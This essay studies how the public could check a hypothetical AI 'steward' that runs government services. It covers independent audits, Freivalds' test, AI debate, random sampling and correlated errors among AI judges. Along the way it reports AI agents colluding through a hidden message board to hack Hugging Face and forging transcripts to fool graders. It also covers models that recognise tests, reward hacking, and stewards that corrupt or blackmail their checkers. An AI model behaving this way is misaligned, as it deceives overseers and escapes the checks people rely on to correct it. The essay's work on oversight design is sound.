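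One proposal is that users should have a right to obtain their own health conversations, and that someone should collect reports of harm, as regulators do for drugs, to reveal patterns that no single doctor would see. Companies' own reports would not be enough under this proposal, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as a harm. Independent researchers would also need continuing access to the systems. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short of the law. Wider access would expose sensitive health information unless the rules limited who could see what.

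*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for technical systems that record *provenance*, meaning where information came from. For a death rate, a useful record would name the people responsible at each of the five stages and list every change they made. A reader who saw the same figure in five newspapers could then trace all five reports back to a single file.

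The record could also make tampering easier to detect. Before sending their count, the volunteers could compute a short code, called a *hash*, from the file's contents and print it in the local newspaper. If the steward later changed 312 deaths to 290, the altered file would produce a different code, and anyone with a copy of the newspaper could discover the change. The code wouldn't show that 312 was correct, and it would be useless if the steward kept the only copy or could replace both the file and the code before anyone else saw them.

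Labels on AI-generated material would help with a narrower problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on the output of generative AI, and DeVerna and colleagues want similar rules for AI-generated medical content around the world. A reader who sees such a label on an article about hospital waiting times learns that an AI system wrote it, but not where its figures came from. If there is no label, a person may have written the article, or someone may have removed the label.

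## Measurements, audits and witnesses outside the steward's control

A record of where a figure came from can identify who first wrote it down, but it can't show that the figure was right. To check that, people need evidence produced without the steward's involvement. Governments, city officials and factories have long reported on themselves, and researchers have sometimes compared those reports with evidence from sources outside the reporters' control.

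### Growth figures and night lights

Governments publish their own growth figures, and a ruler who wants to look successful can exaggerate them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares these figures with satellite records of light at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and a finance ministry can't easily alter what satellites record.

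Light is only a rough guide to growth, so nobody can read the true figure off an image. Martinez tested whether a given increase in light accompanied more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measured how free each country was with Freedom House's index. Suppose that in democracies a 10% increase in light usually accompanies a 3% increase in reported GDP. If autocracies report a 4% increase in GDP for the same increase in light, either light and output are related differently there or the reported figures are too high.

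Luis Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After ten years, a government would report an economy about 7% larger than the real one.

The gap could have causes other than exaggeration, such as different industries or fewer homes with electricity. In a 2018 draft, Martinez found that neither these factors nor the quality of a country's statistical office could account for it. The gap was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. It is hard to see why differences in how countries use light would grow before an election.

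The size of the exaggeration is less certain. The relation between light and GDP varies widely between countries, and estimates that allow for this are markedly lower. The figure is also an average over many autocracies, so it can't show that a particular government reporting 2.7% should have reported 2%.

This is a serious limitation for a public that has only one steward to judge. Analysts abroad could compare the country's lights with those of other countries and would probably notice a gross exaggeration that went on for years. But if the steward ran the street lighting, it could leave more lamps on. Satellites also can't measure many things people want to know, such as whether a hospital treats patients in a fair order.

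### Pollution readings before and after automation

Until about 2012, Chinese cities reported their own counts of "Blue Sky Days", days when air pollution was below a cutoff. According to a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), researchers found signs of manipulation in how the readings clustered at the cutoff. China then built a national network of about 1,500 automated monitoring stations in 367 cities.

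*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings from just before and just after cities automated their air monitoring, which they did on different days. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose at once by 35% and stayed higher. The air itself was unlikely to change on the day the machines took over, so cities had been reporting only about 74% of what the new machines showed.

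Greenstone and colleagues found that the earlier understatement was larger in poorer cities. It was also larger in cities with dirtier air, where officials had more pollution to hide. New instruments can give higher readings even if nobody lied about the old ones, but the instruments alone can't easily explain these differences between cities.

Automation helped in China because it took the readings away from local officials who had a reason to understate them, so its success there doesn't show that automated readings are generally more trustworthy than human ones. If a steward replaced a country's weather observers and air inspectors with its own sensors, the reform might look much the same, but the steward would control the readings meant to check it.

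*Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes how, after a later reform, collusive ties formed through pollution-monitoring contracts and led to under-reporting. A steward could also regain control in a similar way if it awarded the contracts for maintaining the sensors. Or it could skew the readings by keeping traffic away from the streets around the sensors. Residents could guard against this by buying a few hundred cheap sensors and keeping their locations secret.

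### Auditors and the factories that paid them

Many facts leave no trace that a satellite or sensor can detect, so someone has to check them on site. Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who do this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this arrangement affects what the auditors report.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions three times a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

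The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, which the researchers chose at random, the terms changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
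- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges took their own readings at plants under those terms, 59% were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who hadn't measured anything may have found it easiest to write down a number just under the limit, even for plants that were cleaner than that.

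Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old terms falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The new terms reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

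Some false reporting continued. Under the new terms, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee without repeat measurements might only add to the auditor's profit, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. The repeat measurements are a strong check if the colleges are honest, since an auditor who invents ten readings has only about an 11% chance that none is repeated.

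A steward could undermine these terms without bribing anyone if it ran the lottery that assigns the auditors or the laboratory that analyses their samples. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could have turned on their filters for the day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced, but that would be difficult if the steward sold the train tickets and could see where the auditors were going. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant by cutting off its electricity, while parliament might find it hard to penalise a steward that supplied its own electricity.

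### The terms on which outsiders audit AI developers

Most current law relies on AI developers to report on themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

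Illinois will require one every year from January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, applies this rule to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its terms are closer to Gujarat's old ones than to the new ones:

| | Gujarat, old terms | Gujarat, new terms | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
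| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Whether pay can depend on the result | In practice, yes | Only on accuracy | No |
| Repeat measurements | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | No requirement |

The ban on paying for a good result is a real safeguard, and the law also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. This pressure could be worse than in Gujarat, because few companies are large enough to need such an audit, and an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its business. However, these auditors will be much more visible than the firms that measured smoke in Surat, and a scandal could ruin them. Nobody will know which effect is stronger until the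 audits begin.

The auditor will be able to read unredacted documents, although the developer can require her to read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking. She will then report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, but a developer that set itself easy standards could still pass. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, and it may first redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. It must describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can.

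Voluntary arrangements can be even harder to judge from outside. In August 2026, the White House discussed a voluntary framework for AI model testing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be good security reasons for the secrecy. But a citizen learns very little from hearing that a model has passed if she can't find out what the test was.

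Under the Illinois terms, a steward would choose its own auditor, show her the records in rooms it controlled, and make the first decision about what the public could read. Parliament could instead collect the audit fee itself, draw the auditor by lot, and send a second team to repeat part of the work. In Gujarat, the new flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the repeat measurements cost extra, but the expense seems modest for a country that depends on the audit's findings.

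### Victims and insiders as witnesses

Auditors come at intervals and look for what they were told to look for. People who suffer a harm, or happen to see one, can report things no auditor thought to check.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Because Hugging Face had its own servers and staff, it could disclose the breach four days before OpenAI knew of its part in it.

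In another case that year, the Australian government was in a weaker position because it learned from OpenAI about the access to its portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If OpenAI had missed the access or kept quiet about it, Australians might never have known. The admission counts in OpenAI's favour, but it can't show how many similar cases the company has missed or kept quiet about.

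Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, so the rule doesn't help with a breach that only the victim has seen. Members of the public can send in reports too, but officials aren't required to review them, as they are with developers' reports. A hack that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

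Insiders often know more than victims do. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers in Illinois must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on those concerns. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. If a steward had replaced most of its staff with software, such laws would protect hardly anyone.

AI agents might not take the place of those human witnesses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents in the July incident, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to leave each other messages. Of the 533 agents that had been using this message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they were inclined to help their peers. Two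 thousand copies of one model might all make the same decision, without the independent objections that human employees might raise.

### An outside investigation that used inside records

METR's outside investigators got nearly all their evidence from OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. It supplied the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, and it could redact the published report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

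They could still test some of what they received. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts behind a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 searches would have failed. The test couldn't have caught somebody who removed both a transcript and its messages. Hugging Face provided outside support for one fact when it reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

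The records could also have been wrong even if no one at OpenAI had altered them. The agents wanted to fool the program they thought would grade their transcripts, and worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These were all small, obvious experiments, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

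There was also far too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents involved. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

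When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the use of Sol unacceptable and argued that the method would fail catastrophically if AI systems were scheming together. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information. Both comments are fair. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts until they noted in their second draft that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them a much larger set.

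METR also says that its need for good relations with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators, affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search its training data. In this case it had interviews and most of the relevant transcripts.

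The report is good evidence of what the agents did if OpenAI supplied the records honestly, and nothing in it suggests otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was honest. If a steward were investigated on the same terms, the public would have similarly weak evidence of the steward's honesty, which is what they would most want to know about.

### What citizens can learn from their own lives

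Some evidence doesn't depend on anybody's records. A woman knows how long she waited for an operation, and she can ask friends who had one how long they waited. Suppose the steward reports that half of all patients wait less than three weeks, but 12 of the 15 friends she asks waited longer. If the report were true and her friends were typical patients, 12 or more of them would have waited longer less than 2% of the time. A few conversations can therefore give her good reason to doubt a claim about a common experience.

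People learn much less about things they can't easily measure, even when those things are all around them. When Chinese cities automated their pollution readings, online searches for face masks and air filters increased. Residents apparently hadn't known how polluted the air was, even though they had been breathing it.

Rare harms are even harder to notice. Suppose the steward's choice of a cheap drug kills one person in 50,000 each year. That is 200 deaths a year in a country of ten million, but someone who knows 200 people has only about a 4% chance of knowing a victim after ten years. Even if she does, she will see one unexpected death and no pattern. The families could discover the pattern if they found each other, but a steward that ran the country's social networks could prevent this without deleting anything, by not showing one family's posts to another.

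Harms can also be distant in place or time. People in the south won't see the wards in the north that lost their surgeons, and nobody alive today will see what happens if buried waste leaks in a century. A steward that optimized for approval could concentrate on what voters notice, such as clean waiting rooms and punctual buses, and save money on everything else.

Experience can't show people what would have happened under a different government. Suppose the average wait for an operation falls from ten weeks to eight after the steward takes over. Citizens will correctly see an improvement. But if human managers with the same new equipment would have cut the wait to four weeks, the steward has left waits longer than they needed to be, and citizens can't know this from experience because they never had the shorter waits. The researchers in Gujarat could tell that their reform had reduced pollution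 only because half of the plants had stayed on the old terms. A country could learn something similar by leaving one region under human management.

### The cost of keeping people able to check

Independent channels need people who can count, audit and investigate without the steward's help, and they will lose those skills if they never use them. For simple records, keeping the skills costs little. Registering deaths on paper in a tenth of the country would mean about 9,100 records a year, which at two hours each is work for about 11 full-time clerks. Keeping 1,000 statisticians, accountants and pathologists in practice might cost $100 million a year, or $10 per citizen.

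Keeping a region under human management could do far more harm. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die in hospital under human managers, and the steward has reduced this to 36,000. If one region with 5% of the patients kept its human managers, about 200 more people would die there each year. Their deaths would give everyone else information about the steward, but would be very hard to justify to their families if the steward really was that good. Without a comparison of this kind, though, the country would have no reliable way of knowing that the steward was saving 4,000 lives a year. The comparison could also be misleading, because a steward that supplied the region's drugs could make the human managers look worse than they were.

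A cheaper compromise would be to let the steward run the hospitals but have people keep the records and review a sample of the decisions. People could then still check what happened, though they might not be able to take over. Even this arrangement would always be at risk of budget cuts, because a survey whose results have matched the steward's for ten years looks like a waste of money. Parliament could make the spending easier to defend by occasionally planting errors in the figures and publishing how many the statisticians caught.

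The strongest objection to spending the money is that a sufficiently capable steward could corrupt all of these channels. It could alter the counts after the clerks handed them over, and it might persuade or blackmail the clerks. If so, the checks would fail when people needed them most.

The objection limits how much a citizen can learn from a clean result. Suppose 60 out of 100 stewards are honest, and 20 of the 40 dishonest ones can corrupt every channel. The checks would expose the other 20. A citizen whose steward passed would know it was one of the remaining 80, 60 of which are honest, so her confidence that it is honest should rise from 60% to 75%. If every dishonest steward could corrupt every channel, her confidence should stay at 60%.

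But exposing half of the dishonest stewards would be well worth $10 a person. The checks might also improve the behaviour of stewards that expected to be caught, as they apparently did with the plants in Gujarat. They would also catch honest mistakes, since a steward has no reason to corrupt anyone to hide those.

Corrupting people is also risky for a steward. If it needed the silence of 200 clerks, and each had an independent 2% chance of speaking out in a given year, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would do so. That figure is much less reassuring if a single argument could persuade them all to stay silent, for example that publishing the true figures would cause a deadly panic. Clerks who worked in separate offices, answered to different employers and published their own totals would be harder to win over all at once.

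The objection becomes stronger as the steward becomes more capable, which is a reason to set up the checks early. A new steward probably couldn't corrupt a paper register kept in forty towns, and the results from its first years would at least show whether it was honest when it could still be caught. If the public waited until it had reason to suspect the steward, it might have to depend on the steward to train the clerks who keep the register.

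## Checking a more capable system by proof, by sample and with other AI systems

Clerks in forty towns can count deaths, but they couldn't repeat a calculation with a trillion steps. A steward's analyses might depend on many calculations of that size, and on arguments too long for any human expert to follow. To check these, people need methods that work even when the checker is much weaker than the system that did the work.

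### Freivalds' test

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one such method in 1977. It tests whether somebody has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly. Suppose the steward is planning the staffing of two hospitals. It knows how many operations each carries out in a day:

| | Hip operations | Heart operations |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 3 |
| South | 1 | 4 |

It also knows how much staff time each operation takes:

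| | Nurse hours | Surgeon hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hip operation | 5 | 1 |
| Heart operation | 6 | 2 |

Multiplying the tables gives the hours each hospital needs. The north needs 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28 nurse hours and 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 surgeon hours. The south needs 29 nurse hours and 9 surgeon hours. Suppose the steward's published answer is right except that it lists 7 surgeon hours for the south instead of 9.

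Anyone could redo this sum. But if each table had 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the ordinary method would take a trillion multiplications. In Freivalds' test, the checker tosses a coin for each column of the answer, and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She then works out a total for each hospital in two ways:

1. She adds up the columns marked 1 in the steward's answer.
2. She adds up the same columns in the staff-time table, then multiplies the results by the numbers of operations.

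If the steward's answer is right, the totals always agree. With the wrong answer, they depend on the coins:

| Coins (nurses, surgeons) | Totals from the steward's answer | Totals from the original tables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Error missed |
| 1, 0 | 28, 29 | 28, 29 | Error missed |
| 0, 1 | 8, 7 | 8, 9 | Error found |
| 1, 1 | 36, 36 | 36, 38 | Error found |

The test misses a wrong answer at most half the time, however large the tables are. If an entry is wrong and the checker has tossed every coin except the one for its column, turning that last coin from tails to heads changes the gap between her two totals for that row by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both outcomes. If she repeats the test 20 times with fresh coins, she will miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows and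 columns, the 20 trials take about 2 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

Thaler (2023) gives a version in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that replaces the coins with powers of a single random number. The checker keeps only remainders after division by a large prime p. For tables with n rows, one trial misses an error with probability at most (n − 1)/p. With 10,000 rows and a prime near a trillion, this bound is about one in 100 million.

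The checker must toss her coins after the steward has committed to an answer. If it had known she would toss 1, 0, it could have put any numbers in the surgeons' column without being caught. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore requires the answer to be final before anyone draws the secret random numbers. It also ties the original tables to recorded copies, because otherwise a program could verify one product and then use another.

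Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying tables like these, so the test could help people confirm which model produced an answer. *Maverick* (2026) applies this kind of check to language-model computations that a user has outsourced. The test saves no work when one of the tables has only a single column, because checking the product then takes as much work as computing it. A parliament could use such checks to confirm that the steward's decisions came from the version it had approved, but not to find out whether those decisions were good.

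### Questions that a false claimant can't answer

In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker asks a powerful prover random questions that will probably expose a false claim. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind inspector has two balls that look identical to her, and the steward says they are different colours. She shows it both balls, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks whether she did. If the balls were identical, the steward could only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

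Reid's liar could pass as honest by saying "yes", but a steward with a false claim would have to guess coin tosses it couldn't see. Still, the inspector has learned only that the steward can tell the balls apart, which is less than the steward claimed. It might be using a scratch on one of them.

By the early 1990s, theorists had proved that interactive proofs can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if that would take an extremely long time. Thaler writes that a phone could in principle monitor a powerful but untrusted supercomputer. The first general methods would have taken the prover, the computer whose work is being checked, trillions of years even on short computations. General methods have become much faster in the last decade, but they still require some extra computation, mainly by the prover.

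Some of these proofs are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal only that the claim is true. With medical records, for example, a steward could prove that a file whose hash it had already published contained exactly 91,000 records of deaths, without revealing who had died.

### Debates between AI systems

Interactive proofs work only for claims that can be stated mathematically. *AI debate*, which researchers proposed in 2018, is meant to work for ordinary arguments too. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI judges which is right. A judge who couldn't find a flaw in a 500-page budget herself might recognise it if one of the debaters pointed it out.

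Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has a million simple steps, each with two inputs and one output, she reads about 20 binary digits to identify the step and three more to check it. But the result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that the honest one can always find the error. Whether debates between real language models would be this efficient is an open question.

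Debaters with limited power face the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both know one exists. This happened in earlier experiments without anyone planning it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in which the second debater gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, and the first must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the first debater loses.

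The drawback is that an honest debater will also lose if its only available argument would fail after small changes in those probabilities. An earlier version of the main theorem defined this kind of stability wrongly and had to be corrected, which shows that someone competent must check even a mathematical guarantee.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this method by letting the second debater choose a sub-claim at random. Suppose the steward claims that most of a country's 99 hospitals are safe, and lists 66 as safe. If the claim is false, at most 49 are safe, so at least 17 of the 66 are unsafe. A visit to one listed hospital, chosen at random, would then have more than a one in four chance of finding an unsafe one.

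If the steward listed only 50 as safe, a single false listing could make its claim untrue, and the second debater might have to visit all 50 to find it. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the second debater can instead show that the argument is too fragile, and the steward's side loses. This seems reasonable when people have to judge what counts as safe, since nobody should rely on a conclusion that one borderline case would reverse.

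The savings grow if each sub-claim has sub-claims of its own. With three levels and 99 sub-claims per claim, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the second debater has a one in four chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each level, it will reach a false claim at the bottom in one debate out of 64, on average. About 190 debates would give it a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better without assuming more about how people judge. But their guarantee holds only if the judge gets the final, simple claim right.

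### How well debate works with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but it didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead.

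Debate clearly helped these judges, but their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't much better than chance. They began below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of one model deliberated, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

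Carro and colleagues point out that the results of earlier experiments also conflicted. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat judges answering by themselves. A steward's debaters would have documents the public hadn't read. But the researchers supplied the text in the experiments, whereas a steward might have written the documents its debaters quoted.

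People can also favour the side that presents its case better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Both sides had the same evidence from the story, but changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only changes that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style might matter less. A steward that had learned from millions of conversations what persuades people might sway them more than these changes did.

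Debate might be more useful in training AI systems than in persuading the public. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead.

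Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake. The researchers could tell who deserved to win because they had the correct answers, which people judging a steward's policies wouldn't have.

All these methods become less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the system grew stronger.

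### What a proof leaves open

Suppose the steward proves that its records contain 91,000 deaths in a population of ten million. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the recorded death rate is 9.1 per 1,000. The proof would be just as valid if the steward had left out another 9,000 deaths, because it covers only what is in the records. Somebody still has to compare the records with the deaths that actually occurred.

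Debate can reduce the judge's work by narrowing a dispute about a whole budget to the number of deaths on one ward. She can check a disputed multiplication herself, but if one debater says three people died and the other says five, she needs a witness or a record that the steward couldn't alter.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests this may be the more common difficulty. It argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world. For example, a steward might recommend against a drug because it has noticed a pattern in 40 million medical histories. No calculation would show whether the histories were genuine or whether the pattern would hold for future patients.

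A proof also can't show that the steward is pursuing the right goal. The steward could prove that no other timetable for surgeons would give a shorter average wait, but people in the north might still object that an average ignores where the waiting happens. Someone has to choose which claim to prove, and a steward that made the choice could pick one that was true but irrelevant.

### Checking a random sample

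A report's claims about the world don't come with proofs, but people can check a random sample of them and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose 5% of the figures in a very long report are false. The chance that 60 figures chosen at random are all true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty random checks therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false figure, whether the report contains 10,000 figures or ten million.

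This assumes that the checkers always recognise a false figure. If they recognised only four out of five, their chance of finding at least one would fall to about 91%. It also assumes that they choose each figure independently. If one hospital in 20 supplied only false figures, and the checkers took all 60 figures from a single hospital, they would probably find nothing wrong.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare lies. If only one figure in 1,000 is false, people would need about 3,000 checks to have the same 95% chance of finding a false one. If a steward falsified only one figure in a report of 10,000, perhaps the one that justified keeping it in power, 60 random checks would miss it more than 99% of the time. Checkers should therefore always examine the few figures that matter most and sample the rest at random.

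A clean sample is evidence only about the figures people could have chosen to check, which may be only some of those in the report. Suppose outsiders could check 2,000 of the 10,000 figures but not the other 8,000. If the steward put all 500 false figures among the 8,000, outsiders would find none of them even if they checked all 2,000. The steward could, for example, report deaths and waiting times accurately but invent estimates of how many lives a new policy had saved.

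The sample is also worthless if the steward can find out in advance which figures people will check, just as Freivalds' test is if the coin tosses are known in advance. This is fairly easy to prevent for a published report. The steward publishes a hash of the full report, and officials then draw the figures by lot in public. The steward can't correct the drawn figures afterwards, because the report would no longer match the hash.

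### Tests that a system can recognise

Staged tests are harder to protect. Parliament might want to know how the steward would behave during a coup or an epidemic before one happened. It would have to simulate the emergency, and the steward might recognise the simulation.

Current AI systems can already tell, to some extent, when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this ability, along with models' tendency to exploit loopholes in tests, has made testing before release less reliable. They warn that developers could release a model without noticing a dangerous capability. A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them, but its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

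Suppose a dishonest steward recognises nine out of ten tests and never lies in those, but lies in 5% of all other cases. Sixty staged tests would then have only a 26% chance of catching a lie, compared with 95% if it recognised none of them. People who wrongly believed it recognised none would take a clean result as much stronger evidence of honesty than it was.

Parliament could make its tests harder for the steward to recognize by building them from real cases. It could also give the steward a reason to behave well in every emergency by leaving it unsure which ones were tests. This wouldn't work for an emergency that was impossible to fake, such as one in which the steward could see that it already controlled the army.

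### Whether different AI systems make different mistakes

Human checkers would soon run out of time, as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's transcripts, so they might reasonably hand most of the reading to other AI systems. The benefit depends on whether those systems notice mistakes that the steward misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would produce 33% agreement if each question had three equally tempting wrong answers. Models with the same maker or a similar design shared more mistakes. The more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed.

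*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found an even closer match between the errors of AI judges. In 82 of 83 cases where one judging model was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three other judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. None of the panels tested was significantly more accurate than its best single member.

A model had already made a confident mistake in each of these cases, so they were probably harder or more misleading than most. Some of the official answers might also have been wrong. But a public that relied on the panel to catch the first judge's mistakes would have caught at most one.

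In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges checked solutions to science problems for answers reached by a shortcut instead of the skill being tested. Out of 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Gemini and Claude agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1. So people can't tell from the company names whether two AI judges will differ.

The same work found that judges miss shortcuts in problems that are too hard for them. These would be the problems on which people most needed a steward's help. Judges' mistakes also tend to favour the steward. *SLMJury* (2026) found that about 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best small models it tested involved accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one.

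Adding AI checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of false figures. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss one false figure in 1,000. But if 6% of false figures are of a kind that none of them can recognise, all three will miss at least 60 in 1,000. Ten more checkers with the same blind spot would miss those 60 too.

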